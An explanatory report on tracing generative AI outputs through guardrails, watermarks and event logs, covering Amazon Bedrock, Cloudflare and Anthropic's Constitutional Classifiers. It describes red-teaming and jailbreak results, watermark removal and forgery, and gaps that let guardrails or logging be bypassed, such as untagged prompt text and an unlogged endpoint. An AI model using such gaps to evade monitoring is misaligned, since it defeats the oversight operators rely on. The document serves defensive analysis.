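# Guardrails, content provenance and event logging in generative AI services: what each contributes to traceability

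## What it takes to trace an AI output

A generative AI service, such as ChatGPT or Claude, produces text, images, audio or video from a user's prompt. The model runs on the operator's computers, but the user can copy, edit and post the output anywhere. Traceability is the ability to establish afterwards which service, request and account an output came from, and which checks the service ran. A newspaper may want to trace a photograph that a reader sent in, and an operator may want to find a customer who keeps misusing its model.

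Tracing an output comes down to four questions:

- Did this output come from this service?
- Which request produced it?
- Which account sent the request?
- Which checks ran, and with what result?

Someone who needs one of these answers can often do without the rest. The newspaper needs to know whether the picture is synthetic but has little use for the account, while the police may have the opposite need. The quality of an answer also depends on who can check it. *A Faceted Proposal for Transparent Attribution of AI-Assisted Text Production* (2026) grades the traceability of AI-assisted writing on a five-step scale and puts full logs with model versions and intermediate drafts one step below the top. The top step requires provenance that can be independently verified, presumably because readers would otherwise have to take the author's word for the logs. The proposal warns that even a text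 at the top step can be poor.

### Guardrails, provenance marks and event logs

A guardrail is a check outside the main model's training that screens requests, responses or both, and can block, alter or flag them. Many guardrails are classifiers, models that score text or images for a category such as violent content. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* describes several guardrails used in sequence. A language model compares the user's request with OpenAI's policies before the image model receives it. A separate safety model then examines the text and any uploaded pictures, and later the finished image, before the user sees anything. The finished image doesn't show which checks were run, so a guardrail helps an investigator only if the service recorded its decision.

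A provenance mark is a machine-readable sign, in or attached to content, of where the content came from. The common kinds are the Content Credential, a digitally signed record of a file's origin and edits, and the watermark, a hidden pattern in the pixels, sound or wording that a matching detector can find. OpenAI puts both on its images because the credential holds more detail but platforms and editing tools may strip it out, while the watermark holds less detail but is more likely to survive. Anyone can upload an image to OpenAI's checking tool, and a positive result means an OpenAI tool probably processed the file. The result does not show how much of the image the OpenAI tool made, and the marks contain nothing about the user, the organization or the prompt.

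Lawmakers and regulators encourage provenance marks that don't identify users. According to a summary by IPTC, a news-industry standards body, the European Union's code of practice on marking AI content encourages companies to put more detailed information in their signed metadata but to leave out anything privacy-sensitive. California's statute, in FindLaw's *California Code, Business and Professions Code*, has a separate term, "system provenance data", for marks that nobody could reasonably tie to a particular user.

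A mark can carry a code that leads to a user indirectly. Since 2 August 2026, California has required providers to embed a hidden disclosure in AI-generated images, video and audio. According to an analysis from the California State Assembly, the disclosure must convey, as far as is feasible, the provider's name, the system and its version, the time and date, and a unique identifier. Outsiders can't interpret the identifier, but a provider that has stored it with the original request can look it up.

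An event log is the operator's time-stamped record of what its service did, including requests, responses and guardrail decisions. *AI Sandbox* (2026), a technical report on a shared environment for running models, describes logs that the operator can export for an independent audit, with entries that record the user's identity, the time, the model version and a reference to the data. Such a log can help identify the request and account behind an output and the checks applied to it. But the operator holds the log, so an outsider has to ask for it or get a court order, and then has to trust that it is accurate.

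It is less clear how good these records are in practice. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (2026) finds a gap between official calls for traceability and the detailed, tamper-evident logging that would meet them. In *LAAF*, Chaturvedi, Ahmad and colleagues (2026) reviewed 122 studies of accountability in applications of language models. They rated logging in general as mature, guardrails as moderately mature, and records that tie each output to its model version, prompt and settings as only emerging, with no standard format.

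### One image request, step by step

At 14:02 on 3 March, someone logged in to account 5120 on Easel, an invented image service, asks for an aerial photograph of a flooded town centre. Easel's server assigns the request an identifier, R-881, which it will include in every record about the request. Anthropic's API likewise returns a unique request identifier with every response, which customers can quote when they ask for help.

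Next, Easel checks the input. A classifier scores the prompt 0.22 for deceptive content, on a scale from 0 to 1. Easel blocks anything above a threshold of 0.80, so the request goes through. Lowering the threshold would block more harmful requests but also more harmless ones, which are false positives. Raising it would reduce false positives but let more harmful requests through, which are false negatives. Reducing both kinds of error requires a better classifier.

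Watermark detectors face the same trade-off. OpenAI tested its text watermark with a detector that wrongly reported 1% of unmarked passages, which would mean about 10,000 false reports for every million unmarked passages. At that setting, the detector found 69.0% of the marked passages in Spanish, the best of 24 languages, and 42.2% in Romanian, the worst. OpenAI later strengthened the mark for the weaker languages. Image watermarks can do far better. Wang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Reject and Report*, tested an image watermark at a false positive rate of one in a million, and their detector still accepted at least 99% of genuine marked images.

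Chaturvedi and colleagues treat the choice of threshold as an accountability decision as well as a technical one, and they want it justified in writing. Their example concerns classifiers that catch unsupported claims, but the same reasoning applies to Easel. An investigator who reads "passed, 0.22" learns little without knowing the threshold that applied that day. Easel therefore records the threshold and the classifier's version along with the score.

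The model now generates the picture, and the output check scores it 0.61, which is closer to the threshold but still a pass. It is hard to say whether this is a false negative, even when looking at the picture, because a synthetic flood image is harmless until somebody posts it as news.

Easel then embeds a watermark in the image's pixels and attaches a Content Credential with the company's name, the model version, the time and a mark identifier, M-307. It signs the credential by using a secret key to compute a digital signature from the credential's exact contents. Anyone with the matching public key can confirm that the holder of the secret key signed those contents and that nobody has altered them since. A valid signature doesn't show whether the picture is accurate. Young, Vaughan and colleagues (2026) write in *Media Integrity and Authentication*, a Microsoft study, that readers can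 rely on signed provenance only as far as they trust the signer.

Finally, Easel computes a cryptographic hash of the finished file, a short string of fixed length that any computer can reproduce from the same file. Changing one pixel gives a completely different string, and nobody can feasibly reconstruct the picture from the hash or make a second file with the same hash. Easel logs the hash so that it can later confirm that a file is exactly the one it delivered, even if it has not kept a copy.

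Hashes also let companies refer to people without naming them. OpenAI's *Safety best practices* asks developers who build on its models to send an identifier for each end user, made by hashing the username or email address. OpenAI can then see that one person is behind a series of abusive requests without learning who it is. The developer, who has the original username or address, can compute the same hash and find the user. So when someone uses a model through a developer's app, tracing an output to that person takes records from both companies.

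By the time the picture appears on screen, Easel has stored the request with its account and time, the results of both checks, the model version, and the mark identifier with the file's hash, all under R-881.

### What an investigator can recover

Two weeks later, the picture is circulating as a news photograph of a real flood. How far an investigator can trace it depends on the evidence available.

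| Question | Image alone | Log alone | Image and log together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did it come from Easel? | Yes, if a mark survives | Easel made many images; the log does not show that this is one of them | Yes, if the mark identifier or the hash matches |
| Which request? | Unknown | Any of thousands | R-881 |
| Which account? | Unknown | Any of thousands | 5120 |
| Which checks ran? | Unknown | Results for every request, with no way to pick the right one | Input 0.22 and output 0.61, both passes |

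When only the image is available, tracing it depends on the mark. Only a positive result is of much use, because a missing mark does not rule out a service as the source. OpenAI says its checking tool may find nothing in a file that did come from OpenAI if the file predates the marks, came from a product that does not add them, or lost them through editing or conversion.

With only the log, Easel's staff could search for prompts about floods and might find forty candidates, but without the circulating picture they could not tell which was the right one.

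Matching an image to its log entry is the hard part. If the file is untouched, its hash matches the one in the log and identifies the entry. Once a social media platform has compressed the image, the hash no longer matches, and the link depends on the identifier in the mark. If the credential is gone and the watermark shows only that Easel made the image, the investigator still has forty candidates, but can now compare them with the picture.

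A fingerprint, a compact code that Easel computes from the picture's general appearance, could help at that point because a slightly altered copy still matches. Young and colleagues recommend that a person review such matches, since different pictures can share a code, and they do not think fingerprints can give high-confidence results. They have more confidence in a watermark that leads back to a signed record in storage. But according to The Decoder's *Microsoft's research argues AI media authentication doesn't work reliably*, only 20 of the 60 combinations of marking methods that the Microsoft team modelled gave high-confidence authentication.

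If the link is correct and leads the investigator to account 5120, the investigator still has to identify the person who used it. Somebody may have stolen the password, or an office may share the login. Payment details and network addresses can narrow down the possibilities, if Easel kept them.

Whether Easel kept anything depends on its retention period, which is how long an operator keeps a record before deleting it. Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?*, a help page for users of Claude's consumer versions, shows how much these periods can vary. After a user deletes a conversation, Anthropic removes it from its storage within 30 days. If the company's automated systems have flagged a conversation for violating its usage policy, Anthropic keeps the text for up to two years and the classifier scores for up to seven. It may keep any conversation longer where the law or a dispute requires.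 An investigator who arrived in the fifth year might therefore find the scores for a flagged conversation but not the text needed to judge whether they were right.

Marks have no such expiry date. If the flood picture resurfaces after Easel has deleted its records, the credential may still carry the number M-307, but Easel will no longer have a record that matches it.

### Three adversaries

Much of the loss described so far happens without bad intent, as when platforms compress files or operators delete old data. Other failures are deliberate, and the people who cause them have different goals.

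Some users who want forbidden output try to get past the guardrails, often with a jailbreak, an input that gets a model to produce what its safeguards are meant to prevent. OpenAI tested the two models behind ChatGPT Images 2.5 on prompts it had written to elicit prohibited images. These images got through on 1.09% of the prompts with one model and 1.41% with the other. For the first model, the rate ranged from zero for extremism to 2.86% for a category that covers violent and nonviolent wrongdoing. The prompts were deliberately hard, so these rates do not describe everyday traffic.

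This adversary is in one way the easiest to trace, because every attempt passes through the operator's own system under some account. A person who tries a hundred times and succeeds once may leave dozens of flags behind. OpenAI reports that it reviews conversations for biological misuse after the fact and suspends some accounts where it detects a continuing pattern. An attempt that works the first time is harder to find, because the classifier didn't flag it and nobody has a reason to look at that exchange in the log.

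Another adversary already has an output, perhaps a permissible one, and wants to hide where it came from by removing its mark. If this succeeds, the file looks like one that was never marked, and the operator receives no signal that anything has happened. The operator's log is intact, but the mark can no longer be used to find the right entry. California's rules try to limit this by requiring durable marks, and they also cover businesses that switch the marks off at the source. *New California AI Disclosure Rules Become Operative* (2026), a client note from the law firm Morgan Lewis, explains that a provider who learns that a licensee has disabled the hidden disclosure must revoke the licence within 96 hours. This revocation rule does not address users who tamper with finished files.

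The remaining adversary is the forger, who wants to pin an output on someone else. *Mitigating Watermark Forgery in Generative Models via Randomized Key Selection* (2025) gives the example of an attacker who uses a freely available model to produce text denying historical events, then adds a commercial provider's watermark so that the provider takes the blame. A forger can also make real evidence look synthetic by putting an AI company's mark on a genuine photograph. Young and colleagues call such moves "reversal" attacks. They also undermine genuine marks, because a mark that others can fake is weak evidence about any image that carries it.

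Wang and colleagues tested how well image watermarks resist forgery. An earlier scheme designed to resist it still accepted up to 55.0% of one type of forgery and up to 46.2% of another. Their own scheme ties the watermark to the image's content, so a mark copied onto different content no longer matches. It accepted none of the first type and at most 1.8% of the second. These results assume that the forger does not have the owner's secrets and cannot query the detector.

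Wang and colleagues also argue that a detector should do more than reject a forgery. If it reports only "no watermark", the forgery can't be told apart from ordinary unmarked photographs, and the company never learns that it is under attack. Their detector therefore returns a separate verdict for forgeries and alerts the owner.

An event log gives a falsely accused operator some defence. If Easel finds no request that could have produced the picture, that counts in its favour, provided the log is complete and reaches back far enough. Outsiders may still suspect that Easel deleted the entry, but a tamper-evident log, designed to expose later changes, can reduce that doubt. In Wang and colleagues' scheme, the copied mark also contains the index number of the image the forger took it from. If the operator logs that number, it can look up which account requested the original. The account's owner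 may be the forger, or may only have posted a picture that the forger found.

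## All three controls in one cloud service: Amazon Bedrock

Amazon Bedrock is a cloud service from Amazon Web Services (AWS) that lets companies build products on models from Anthropic, Cohere, Stability AI and other developers without running the models themselves. Bedrock offers a configurable guardrail and two kinds of log, and text from recent Claude models carries a watermark. Unlike Easel, Bedrock splits the operator's job between two companies. AWS runs the infrastructure, while the customer building the product chooses most of the settings and holds the most detailed log.

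A hypothetical travel insurer has a chat assistant on its website that runs on Claude through Bedrock. A policyholder asks about a cancelled flight and includes a card number, hoping to speed things up.

### From the question to the answer

Bedrock checks that message only if someone has set up a guardrail. AWS's *Detect and filter harmful content by using Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* lists filters for six categories of harmful content (hate, insults, sexual content, violence, misconduct and attempts to manipulate the model), for topics and words the customer wants to ban, and for personal data. Other filters test whether an answer agrees with a source document or a set of logical rules. In the basic arrangement, the insurer's software specifies a guardrail and its version in each request, and Bedrock applies it.

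According to AWS's *How Amazon Bedrock Guardrails works*, Bedrock runs all the input filters at the same time. If one intervenes, Bedrock discards the model call and returns a message the insurer wrote in advance. Otherwise Claude answers and the filters check the answer. Bedrock can then deliver it unchanged, mask the sensitive parts or replace the whole answer with the preset message. The filters don't examine the reasoning that some models write before they answer. The insurer pays only for the input check if the guardrail blocks the question, but for both checks and the model's answer if it blocks the answer.

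The insurer can edit a draft of its guardrail and then save a numbered version, which AWS's *Test your guardrail* describes as a snapshot of the settings. An investigator who knows the version can look up which filters applied to a request and how strict they were. But the version number doesn't identify the models behind the filters. AWS updates those periodically without any action by the customer, so the same message could pass version 3 in March and fail it in September. Easel logged its classifier's version for this reason, but the fields that AWS lists for its guardrail records include the guardrail's version and not the version of the model behind each filter.

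Bedrock reports to the insurer's software whether the guardrail intervened, but gives the reasons only on request, in a fuller assessment that AWS calls a trace. The trace lists each filter that the text violated, with the category, confidence level, strictness setting and resulting action. For a banned word or a piece of personal data, it also quotes the matching text. Another field shows how many of the total characters the guardrail examined, since a customer can have it check only part of a prompt. AWS's *GuardrailAssessment* adds that the assessment from Converse, one of Bedrock's programming interfaces, can include the guardrail's identifier, version and owner.

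This information is more helpful when a request is refused than when it passes. Because the lists cover violations, the trace of a request that passed may show little more than that it passed, whereas Easel's log included both the score of 0.22 and the threshold.

A customer can also set a filter to detect mode, in which Bedrock takes no action but reports its findings in the trace, according to AWS's *Options for handling harmful content detected by Amazon Bedrock Guardrails*. This lets the insurer count false positives before it starts blocking real customers' messages. However, a harmful message can still reach the model, with only the trace to show that the filter detected it. An insurer that doesn't save its traces may lose that evidence.

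### The invocation log and the audit record

For lasting records, Bedrock customers have two logs. The invocation log, which AWS explains in AWS's *Monitor model invocation using CloudWatch Logs and Amazon S3*, contains the text of requests and answers. CloudTrail is AWS's general audit service and records who did what in a customer's account. AWS's *Monitor Amazon Bedrock API calls using CloudTrail* covers how it works with Bedrock. These are the records that one request can leave if it goes through the service's main web address, bedrock-runtime:

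| Record | Main contents | Default | Identifiers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guardrail trace | Violated filters, confidence, action | Only on request | Guardrail identifier |
| Invocation log | Full request and answer, time, model, caller, length in tokens | Off | `requestId`, `accountId`, `identity.arn` |
| CloudTrail event for the model call | Time, caller, IP address, software, model | On | `requestID`, `eventID`, `accountId` |
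| CloudTrail event for the guardrail check | Whether it checked input or output, violated filters, action | Off; costs extra | `requestID`, `eventID`, guardrail identifier |

An administrator has to turn on the invocation log separately in each Region, AWS's term for a geographic group of data centres. The administrator also chooses which kinds of content to log, such as text, images or video. Each entry holds up to 100 KB of the request and up to 100 KB of the answer. Longer texts and all images go into separate files, and the entry records their location. The log has to be stored in the customer's own account, so a policyholder with a complaint, or a court, would normally have to get it from the insurer.

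CloudTrail starts recording when the customer opens an account. The insurer can look up recent model calls without configuring anything, but it must create a "trail" to keep an ongoing record. AWS's sample event for a model call includes the caller's user name and IP address but not the prompt or the answer. By default, CloudTrail can therefore show that a particular login used a particular model at 21:58, but not what it was used for.

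The obvious way to match entries in the invocation log and CloudTrail is by the request identifier, spelled `requestId` in one log and `requestID` in the other. If the values agree, an investigator can trace a harmful answer in the invocation log to an IP address in CloudTrail. AWS gives explicit instructions for a similar match within CloudTrail. When an answer arrives in pieces, CloudTrail records one event for the call and another when the answer is complete. The completion event's `parentRequestId` field repeats the identifier of the original call. AWS tells customers to count only events whose `eventType` is `AwsApiCall`, to avoid counting one request twice.

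AWS's sample event for a guardrail check has its own `requestID` but no parent field. Customers would benefit from sending a test request to see which identifiers match before they need them for an investigation.

Billing records cannot replace the log, because AWS's cost reports total usage by the hour or day and do not identify individual requests. AWS's *Per-request metadata tagging* is confusing on this point. It states that the reports have no request identifier, but later advises customers to use `requestId` to join the reports to the log.

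### What remains of a blocked request

Suppose the insurer has set its guardrail to block card numbers, and the policyholder sends one. The website shows the preset refusal instead of an answer from Claude, but if invocation logging is on, the log still records the card number. AWS's *Create your guardrail* warns that blocked content appears in the log as plain text. The security company Prowler reports that personal data masked by a guardrail also appears there as plain text, so the log can hold details that were hidden from everyone in the conversation.

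This helps investigations, because anyone checking whether the guardrail should have blocked a text can read exactly what it blocked. It also puts the policyholder at risk, since a thief who gets into the log will find the sensitive material there. AWS suggests that customers who don't want blocked text in the log can turn the log off, but then the text of every other request goes unrecorded too. A less drastic option is to encrypt the storage, which AWS supports, and to let very few people read it.

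CloudTrail can record a refusal without storing the text that was blocked. AWS's sample event, from August 2026, shows that two guardrails checked an input, that one filter found violence with high confidence and another found an email address, and that Bedrock blocked both. The event contains neither the violent passage nor the address. An insurer could keep such events for years at much less risk to its customers, although nobody could use them later to judge whether a refusal was justified. The insurer would have to switch these events on and pay for them. Without them, CloudTrail still records the model call, but the sample event for that call has no field for a guardrail's result.

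When several guardrails examine the same text, the guardrail event lists the guardrails and their assessments but doesn't show which assessment came from which guardrail. AWS warns customers not to infer this from the order. In the sample, an investigator can't tell whether the guardrail that found the email address belonged to the application or to the wider organization. The investigator can determine this from the trace if the software requested it and someone kept it.

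### Who can weaken the controls

In the basic arrangement, a developer at the insurer can avoid the guardrail by leaving its name out of the request. AWS has closed this gap in two steps. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails announces policy based enforcement for responsible AI* (2025) announced a condition that administrators can add to an access policy so that Bedrock rejects any request that doesn't name the required guardrail. In April 2026, AWS made enforced guardrails generally available. Bedrock applies these whether or not a request names them. According to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails supports cross-account safeguards with centralized control and management*, an administrator can impose one on a single account or on every account in an organization, and member accounts can't modify it.

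If an application also specifies its own guardrail, Bedrock applies all the guardrails and enforces the strictest setting, according to AWS's *Apply cross-account safeguards with Amazon Bedrock Guardrails enforcements* (2026). So a developer can add restrictions but can't remove the organization's.

Administrators can still misconfigure enforcement in several ways. Enforcement on a single account needs a separate setting in each Region. A mistyped guardrail identifier can leave the safeguards unenforced and the models unusable. Developers may also tag the parts of a prompt that the guardrail should examine, which saves money when the company has already vetted the rest, but even an enforced guardrail then skips any text they leave untagged. AWS tells administrators who want to prevent this to set the guardrail to ignore the tags. However, the sample policy in the same instructions has the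 tags set to "honor", so an administrator who copies it unchanged will still let developers exclude text from the check.

Someone with enough authority can remove the guardrail or stop the log, but CloudTrail will record the change. The security firm Elastic publishes ready-made alerts that search CloudTrail for these changes. One of them, *AWS Bedrock Guardrail Deleted or Weakened*, flags any deletion or edit of a guardrail or its enforcement settings. It can raise false alarms, since administrators also edit guardrails for good reasons. AWS's own threat-detection service, GuardDuty, monitors for suspicious activity, such as a user logging in from a new location and removing a guardrail.

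Elastic's *AWS Bedrock Model Invocation Logging Disabled or Modified* rates the loss of the invocation log as high severity and checks for it every five minutes, because a single administrative action can disable all the monitoring that relies on the log. Suppose an employee of the insurer turns the log off on a Friday evening and back on on Monday. CloudTrail will show which login did it and when, but the weekend's conversations will be permanently missing. If someone reads the alert on Friday, they can restore logging before most of those conversations are lost.

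### Which marks reach the customer

Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* explains that Anthropic builds Claude's watermark into the text at the model level, so it is present in output from supported models through AWS, Google Cloud and Microsoft Foundry as well as in Anthropic's own products. Neither the insurer nor AWS has to add anything. The preset refusal presumably has no watermark, because the insurer wrote it.

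How far to trust a missing watermark depends on the model and its settings. Anthropic warns that the watermark may be unreliable for six older models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5, if the caller has changed the settings that control how the model chooses its words. Claude Sonnet 4, the model in AWS's sample log entry, isn't on Anthropic's list of supported models. The invocation log records the model's name and the full request, including any such settings, so the insurer can use it to work out whether an answer should have had a watermark before drawing conclusions from its absence.

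Signed metadata is available on fewer platforms than the watermark. Claude adds a Content Credential only when it creates a file, such as a PNG or JPEG image, so the platform must offer Claude's file generation. Anthropic lists its own apps and programming interface, the version of its platform on AWS, and Claude in Microsoft Foundry, but not Bedrock or Google Cloud. If the insurer pastes Claude's answer into a letter and saves it as a PDF, the file will have no credential from Claude, though the watermark may still be in the wording. These commitments cover only Claude. The marks on a picture from another developer's model on Bedrock depend on what that developer or AWS adds.

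The policyholder who receives the letter probably can't test it for a watermark, because the detector is in private preview for organizations such as regulators, police forces, news media and independent researchers, and for some businesses that need to check their own output. The insurer could apply for access, but a member of the public would have to ask one of these organizations whether a machine wrote the letter. Anyone can use Anthropic's free checker to look for a credential in a file.

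### Other clouds and Cloudflare's gateway

Bedrock is not unusual in offering the parts of a traceable service. Using evidence from four vendors, *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) assessed twenty mechanisms for governing AI models during use rather than during training. Fifteen have a technical basis that at least one major provider already runs in production. This is a generous test because, as Ansari acknowledges, the rating covers only whether the technology is available, not how complete or robust it is. A second person rated seven of the twenty mechanisms, agreeing exactly on five and giving ratings one step more cautious on the other two.

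Ansari also found that the mechanisms hold up against adversaries only if the deployer, the company that offers the model to users, cooperates and the users have low to medium capability. None is adequate against a deployer with the resources of a state. The insurer using Bedrock presents a smaller version of this problem, because it is the deployer and can switch off the log that would show what its assistant told people. One advantage of the platform's external checks, such as Bedrock's guardrail, in Ansari's analysis is that they can stay in place even if further training removes the safeguards built into the model.

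Ansari discusses a proposal by Heim and colleagues that cloud companies act as record-keepers and enforcers for governments. At present, Bedrock's default settings give customers a list of calls without the text. Logging the text by default would help investigators, but Ansari points out that monitoring individual queries intrudes on users' privacy far more than monitoring training runs does. The text can include card numbers, which may be one reason a cloud company might prefer to let customers choose whether to log it.

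Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, connects its records more neatly. Its AI Gateway sits between an application and models from several developers. Liao's *Keep AI interactions secure and risk-free with Guardrails in AI Gateway* describes how the guardrail worked at launch. The gateway sent each prompt to Llama Guard, a safety classifier from Meta, and attached the event identifier of the user's original request, so the request and the safety check appeared in the logs with the same identifier. In Liao's example, the gateway blocked a question about stealing company data before it reached an OpenAI model. One log entry recorded the blocked prompt, and another recorded the classifier's verdict and the category that triggered it.

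An investigator with those two entries can tell which check stopped which request, which Bedrock's guardrail event does not show when several guardrails apply. Cloudflare's task was simpler, though, because it had a single classifier that handled only text. The feature could also flag a prompt and let it through, and the shared identifier would then link the flag to the answer the user received.

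### Where the chain breaks

Suppose a policyholder posts an offensive answer and says it came from the insurer's assistant. If the invocation log is on, the insurer's staff can search it for the wording. Unlike a compressed picture, copied and pasted text stays intact. The search should either find a single entry with the time, the model and the request identifier, or give the insurer some grounds to say that its assistant never wrote the answer.

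With the log off, the staff have only CloudTrail, where they can list the calls around the time the policyholder mentions. If the assistant delivers its answers piece by piece, the completion events also give each answer's length in tokens, the word fragments in which models process text. If the night was quiet and one call had an answer of about the right length, the staff might be able to identify the likely request, but they couldn't confirm what the answer said.

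The staff may not have even that much if the assistant uses Bedrock's other web address, bedrock-mantle, which accepts requests in the formats that OpenAI and Anthropic use for their own services. AWS notes that the invocation log does not currently capture calls through this address. CloudTrail doesn't record them by default either, according to AWS's *Monitor bedrock-mantle API calls using CloudTrail*; the customer has to turn that on and pay for it. If the insurer's developers moved the assistant to this address, the default record of its model calls would stop. Even with recording turned on, existing CloudTrail searches could miss the calls because the events appear under a different source name.

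Even a complete log may not identify the policyholder. The insurer's web server calls Bedrock for thousands of people using one set of credentials. AWS's *Frequently asked questions* confirms that when a shared gateway makes the calls, Bedrock records the gateway's role as the caller. The `identity.arn` field would be identical in every entry, and the IP address in CloudTrail would presumably be the server's.

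AWS offers two remedies. The server can open a separate session in each user's name, which then appears in `identity.arn`. Or it can attach a tag with the user's identity to each request, which takes less work but is easier to lose. Bedrock has no setting to require tags and doesn't retain them if the invocation log is off, and bedrock-mantle doesn't support this form of tagging. AWS also advises against putting personal data in tags, though its own example uses an email address. A hashed identifier, like the one OpenAI asks developers to send, would avoid the conflict.

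Tracing the answer from its watermark is even harder. A news organization with access to Anthropic's detector might find Claude's mark in the posted answer, which would indicate that Claude may have written or processed the text. But Anthropic doesn't describe the mark as containing an account, customer or request identifier, so a positive result wouldn't point the journalists to AWS, let alone to the insurer. To learn whose log to ask for, they would need other information, such as the policyholder's account of where the answer came from. Even then, they could match the text to a log entry only by its wording. Heavy paraphrasing or translation can remove the watermark, and it would also keep the posted text from matching the wording in the log.

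## Guardrails under attack: Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers

Bedrock's guardrail records show what a filter decided but not whether it was right. Users often complain when a guardrail blocks a harmless request, but they have no reason to report a harmful one that gets through, and the log shows it as an ordinary pass. Companies pay people to attack their guardrails, a practice called red-teaming, to find out how often this happens. Anthropic has published detailed results for its Constitutional Classifiers, which it built to stop people from using Claude to make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

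### The 2025 design

In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) trained classifiers using a "constitution", a written list of rules defining permitted and prohibited categories of content. For chemical weapons, the rules permit explanations of high-school chemistry and prohibit help with acquiring restricted chemicals. A language model without the usual training to refuse wrote example requests and answers for the categories. The researchers translated these examples and rewrote them in the style of known jailbreaks to add variety. They also added harmless text from contractors to teach the classifiers what to allow. To change what the guardrail blocks, Anthropic can edit the rules, generate new examples and retrain the classifiers.

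The team trained two classifiers on this material. The input classifier examined the request. The output classifier estimated, after each token Claude wrote, how likely the complete answer was to be harmful. If this estimate passed a threshold, the service cut the answer off, although the user might already have seen the beginning.

For the first large test, Anthropic invited 405 people to attack a prototype through HackerOne, a company that runs bug-bounty programmes, and about 183 actively took part. They tried to get answers to ten forbidden questions and could earn up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, a single approach that works on nearly all the questions in a field. Sharma and colleagues estimate that the participants spent 4,720 hours on the attacks, with a 90% confidence interval from 3,242 to 7,417. None of the 113 reports they submitted contained answers to all ten questions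 with at least half the detail that an unguarded model gave. Nine reports reached that level on more than six questions, so the testers did extract some harmful information.

However, the prototype refused about 44% of Claude.ai traffic, far too much for a real product. Its flags would also have been nearly useless to an investigator, because they would have marked almost half of all requests.

One report from this test looked like a universal jailbreak but turned out to exploit a software error that let the service send up to 128 more tokens after the output classifier had flagged an answer. A log that recorded only the classifier's decision would have listed those answers as blocked, even though the user had received the extra text. An investigator therefore needs a record of what the service delivered as well as the classifier's decision.

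The researchers then trained a less strict version that needed less compute and covered only chemical weapons. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), a post about the research, reports an automated test with 10,000 synthetic jailbreak prompts, of which 86% succeeded without the classifiers and 4.4% with them. In a sample of 5,000 real conversations, the classifiers increased refusals by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations, which is too few to rule out chance. The classifiers also increased the compute needed to run the model by 23.7%.

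In February 2025, human attackers also tested the classifiers in a public challenge, again with questions about chemical weapons. Over a week, 339 people spent roughly 3,700 hours on the challenge and held more than 300,000 chats. Nobody got through all eight questions in the first five days, but four participants did in the last two. Anthropic judged one of the four jailbreaks universal and another borderline, and it paid the four winners $55,000 in total.

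Participants had two advantages over a real attacker. An automatic grader told them whether an answer was detailed enough to count, whereas a real attacker would have to test the instructions. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week. It suggested that in normal operation it could look for users who repeatedly triggered the classifiers, investigate them and fix any weakness it found. That would require records of earlier requests.

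### The 2026 design

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, found that the old pair of classifiers could miss harm that was apparent only when the request and the answer were read together, because each classifier examined only one side of the conversation. Attacks that exploited this weakness often made Claude's answers worse. On a test of graduate-level science questions, Claude's accuracy fell from 74.2% to 32.3% under one attack and to 49% under another. An attacker might therefore get past the guardrail but receive bad advice. The difference between the two attacks still worried the researchers, because it suggested that other attacks might reduce accuracy less.

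Anthropic rebuilt the guardrail in stages, starting with an exchange classifier, which scores Claude's answer in the context of the request as Claude writes it. This classifier was harder to bypass than the earlier pair of classifiers, but it took 50% more compute to run.

To reduce the computation required, Anthropic put a smaller classifier in front. It screened every exchange and passed about 10% to a stronger classifier, which made the decision. The small classifier could produce many false positives because each one led to a second check rather than a refusal. Together with newer models and better engineering, this cut computation by a factor of 5.4. Participants in the bounty programme found no universal jailbreak for this version, but expert testers outside the programme did, though they needed substantial effort and automated tools.

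Finally, the researchers replaced the small classifier with a linear probe. As Claude processes text, its network produces a long list of numbers, called activations, for every token. The probe multiplies each activation by a weight learned in training, adds up the results and converts the total to a probability that the exchange is harmful:

*p* = σ(*w* · *a* + *b*)

Here *a* is the list of activations, *w* the list of weights, *b* a constant, and σ a function that turns any number into one between 0 and 1. The probe averages its scores over recent tokens so one odd word doesn't set it off. Since Claude already computes the activations, the probe adds almost no computation. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe on an open model from Google needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, compared with 8 billion for a small separate classifier.

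In the final system, the probe screens all traffic and sends about 5.5% of it to a classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5. The rest has only a probe score. For the exchanges sent on, the system bases its decision on a weighted average, with 55% from the probe's raw score and 45% from the classifier's. If the probe gives 2.0 and the classifier gives −1.0, the combined score is 0.65. The average works better than either score alone because the two tend to make different mistakes. Logs should keep both scores, since 0.65 could also come from two similar scores.

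Cunningham and colleagues compared the four systems. They counted an attack as high-risk if it produced answers at least half as detailed as an unguarded model's on more than five of eight questions.

| System | Computing cost relative to the old pair | High-risk attacks found | Refusals on real traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100% | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% |
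| Exchange classifier | 150% | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then strong classifier | 27.8% | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and classifier | 3.5% | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports a saving in compute of about 40-fold relative to the exchange classifier, which uses the most compute of the four. The saving relative to the old pair is about 29-fold. The paper puts the added compute at roughly 1% of that used to run Claude Opus 4.

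The 0.05% refusal rate, about 500 requests per million, comes from a month in which the final system scored real requests to Claude Sonnet 4.5 in the background. That is far below the 0.38% reported in 2025, but the new architecture may account for little of the drop, because the old design refused only 0.073% when the team rebuilt it for comparison.

Testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours attacking the final system. The one high-risk attack took 30 hours to find. Since no attack got half the detail on all eight questions, this one must have done so on six or seven, which is still a lot of information about weapons. The evidence that the system is more robust than the old pair is encouraging but limited. At the old pair's rate, 198,000 attempts would have produced about four high-risk attacks on average, but chance alone would produce one or none about one time in nine. Anthropic also changed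 the rewards and replaced half the questions between the tests.

### Changes on the Fable models

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 with classifiers for cybersecurity as well as biology and chemistry. When a classifier flags a request in Anthropic's apps, a less capable model (initially Claude Opus 4.8) answers instead. Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* quotes Anthropic's early figure that more than 95% of sessions involved no fallback.

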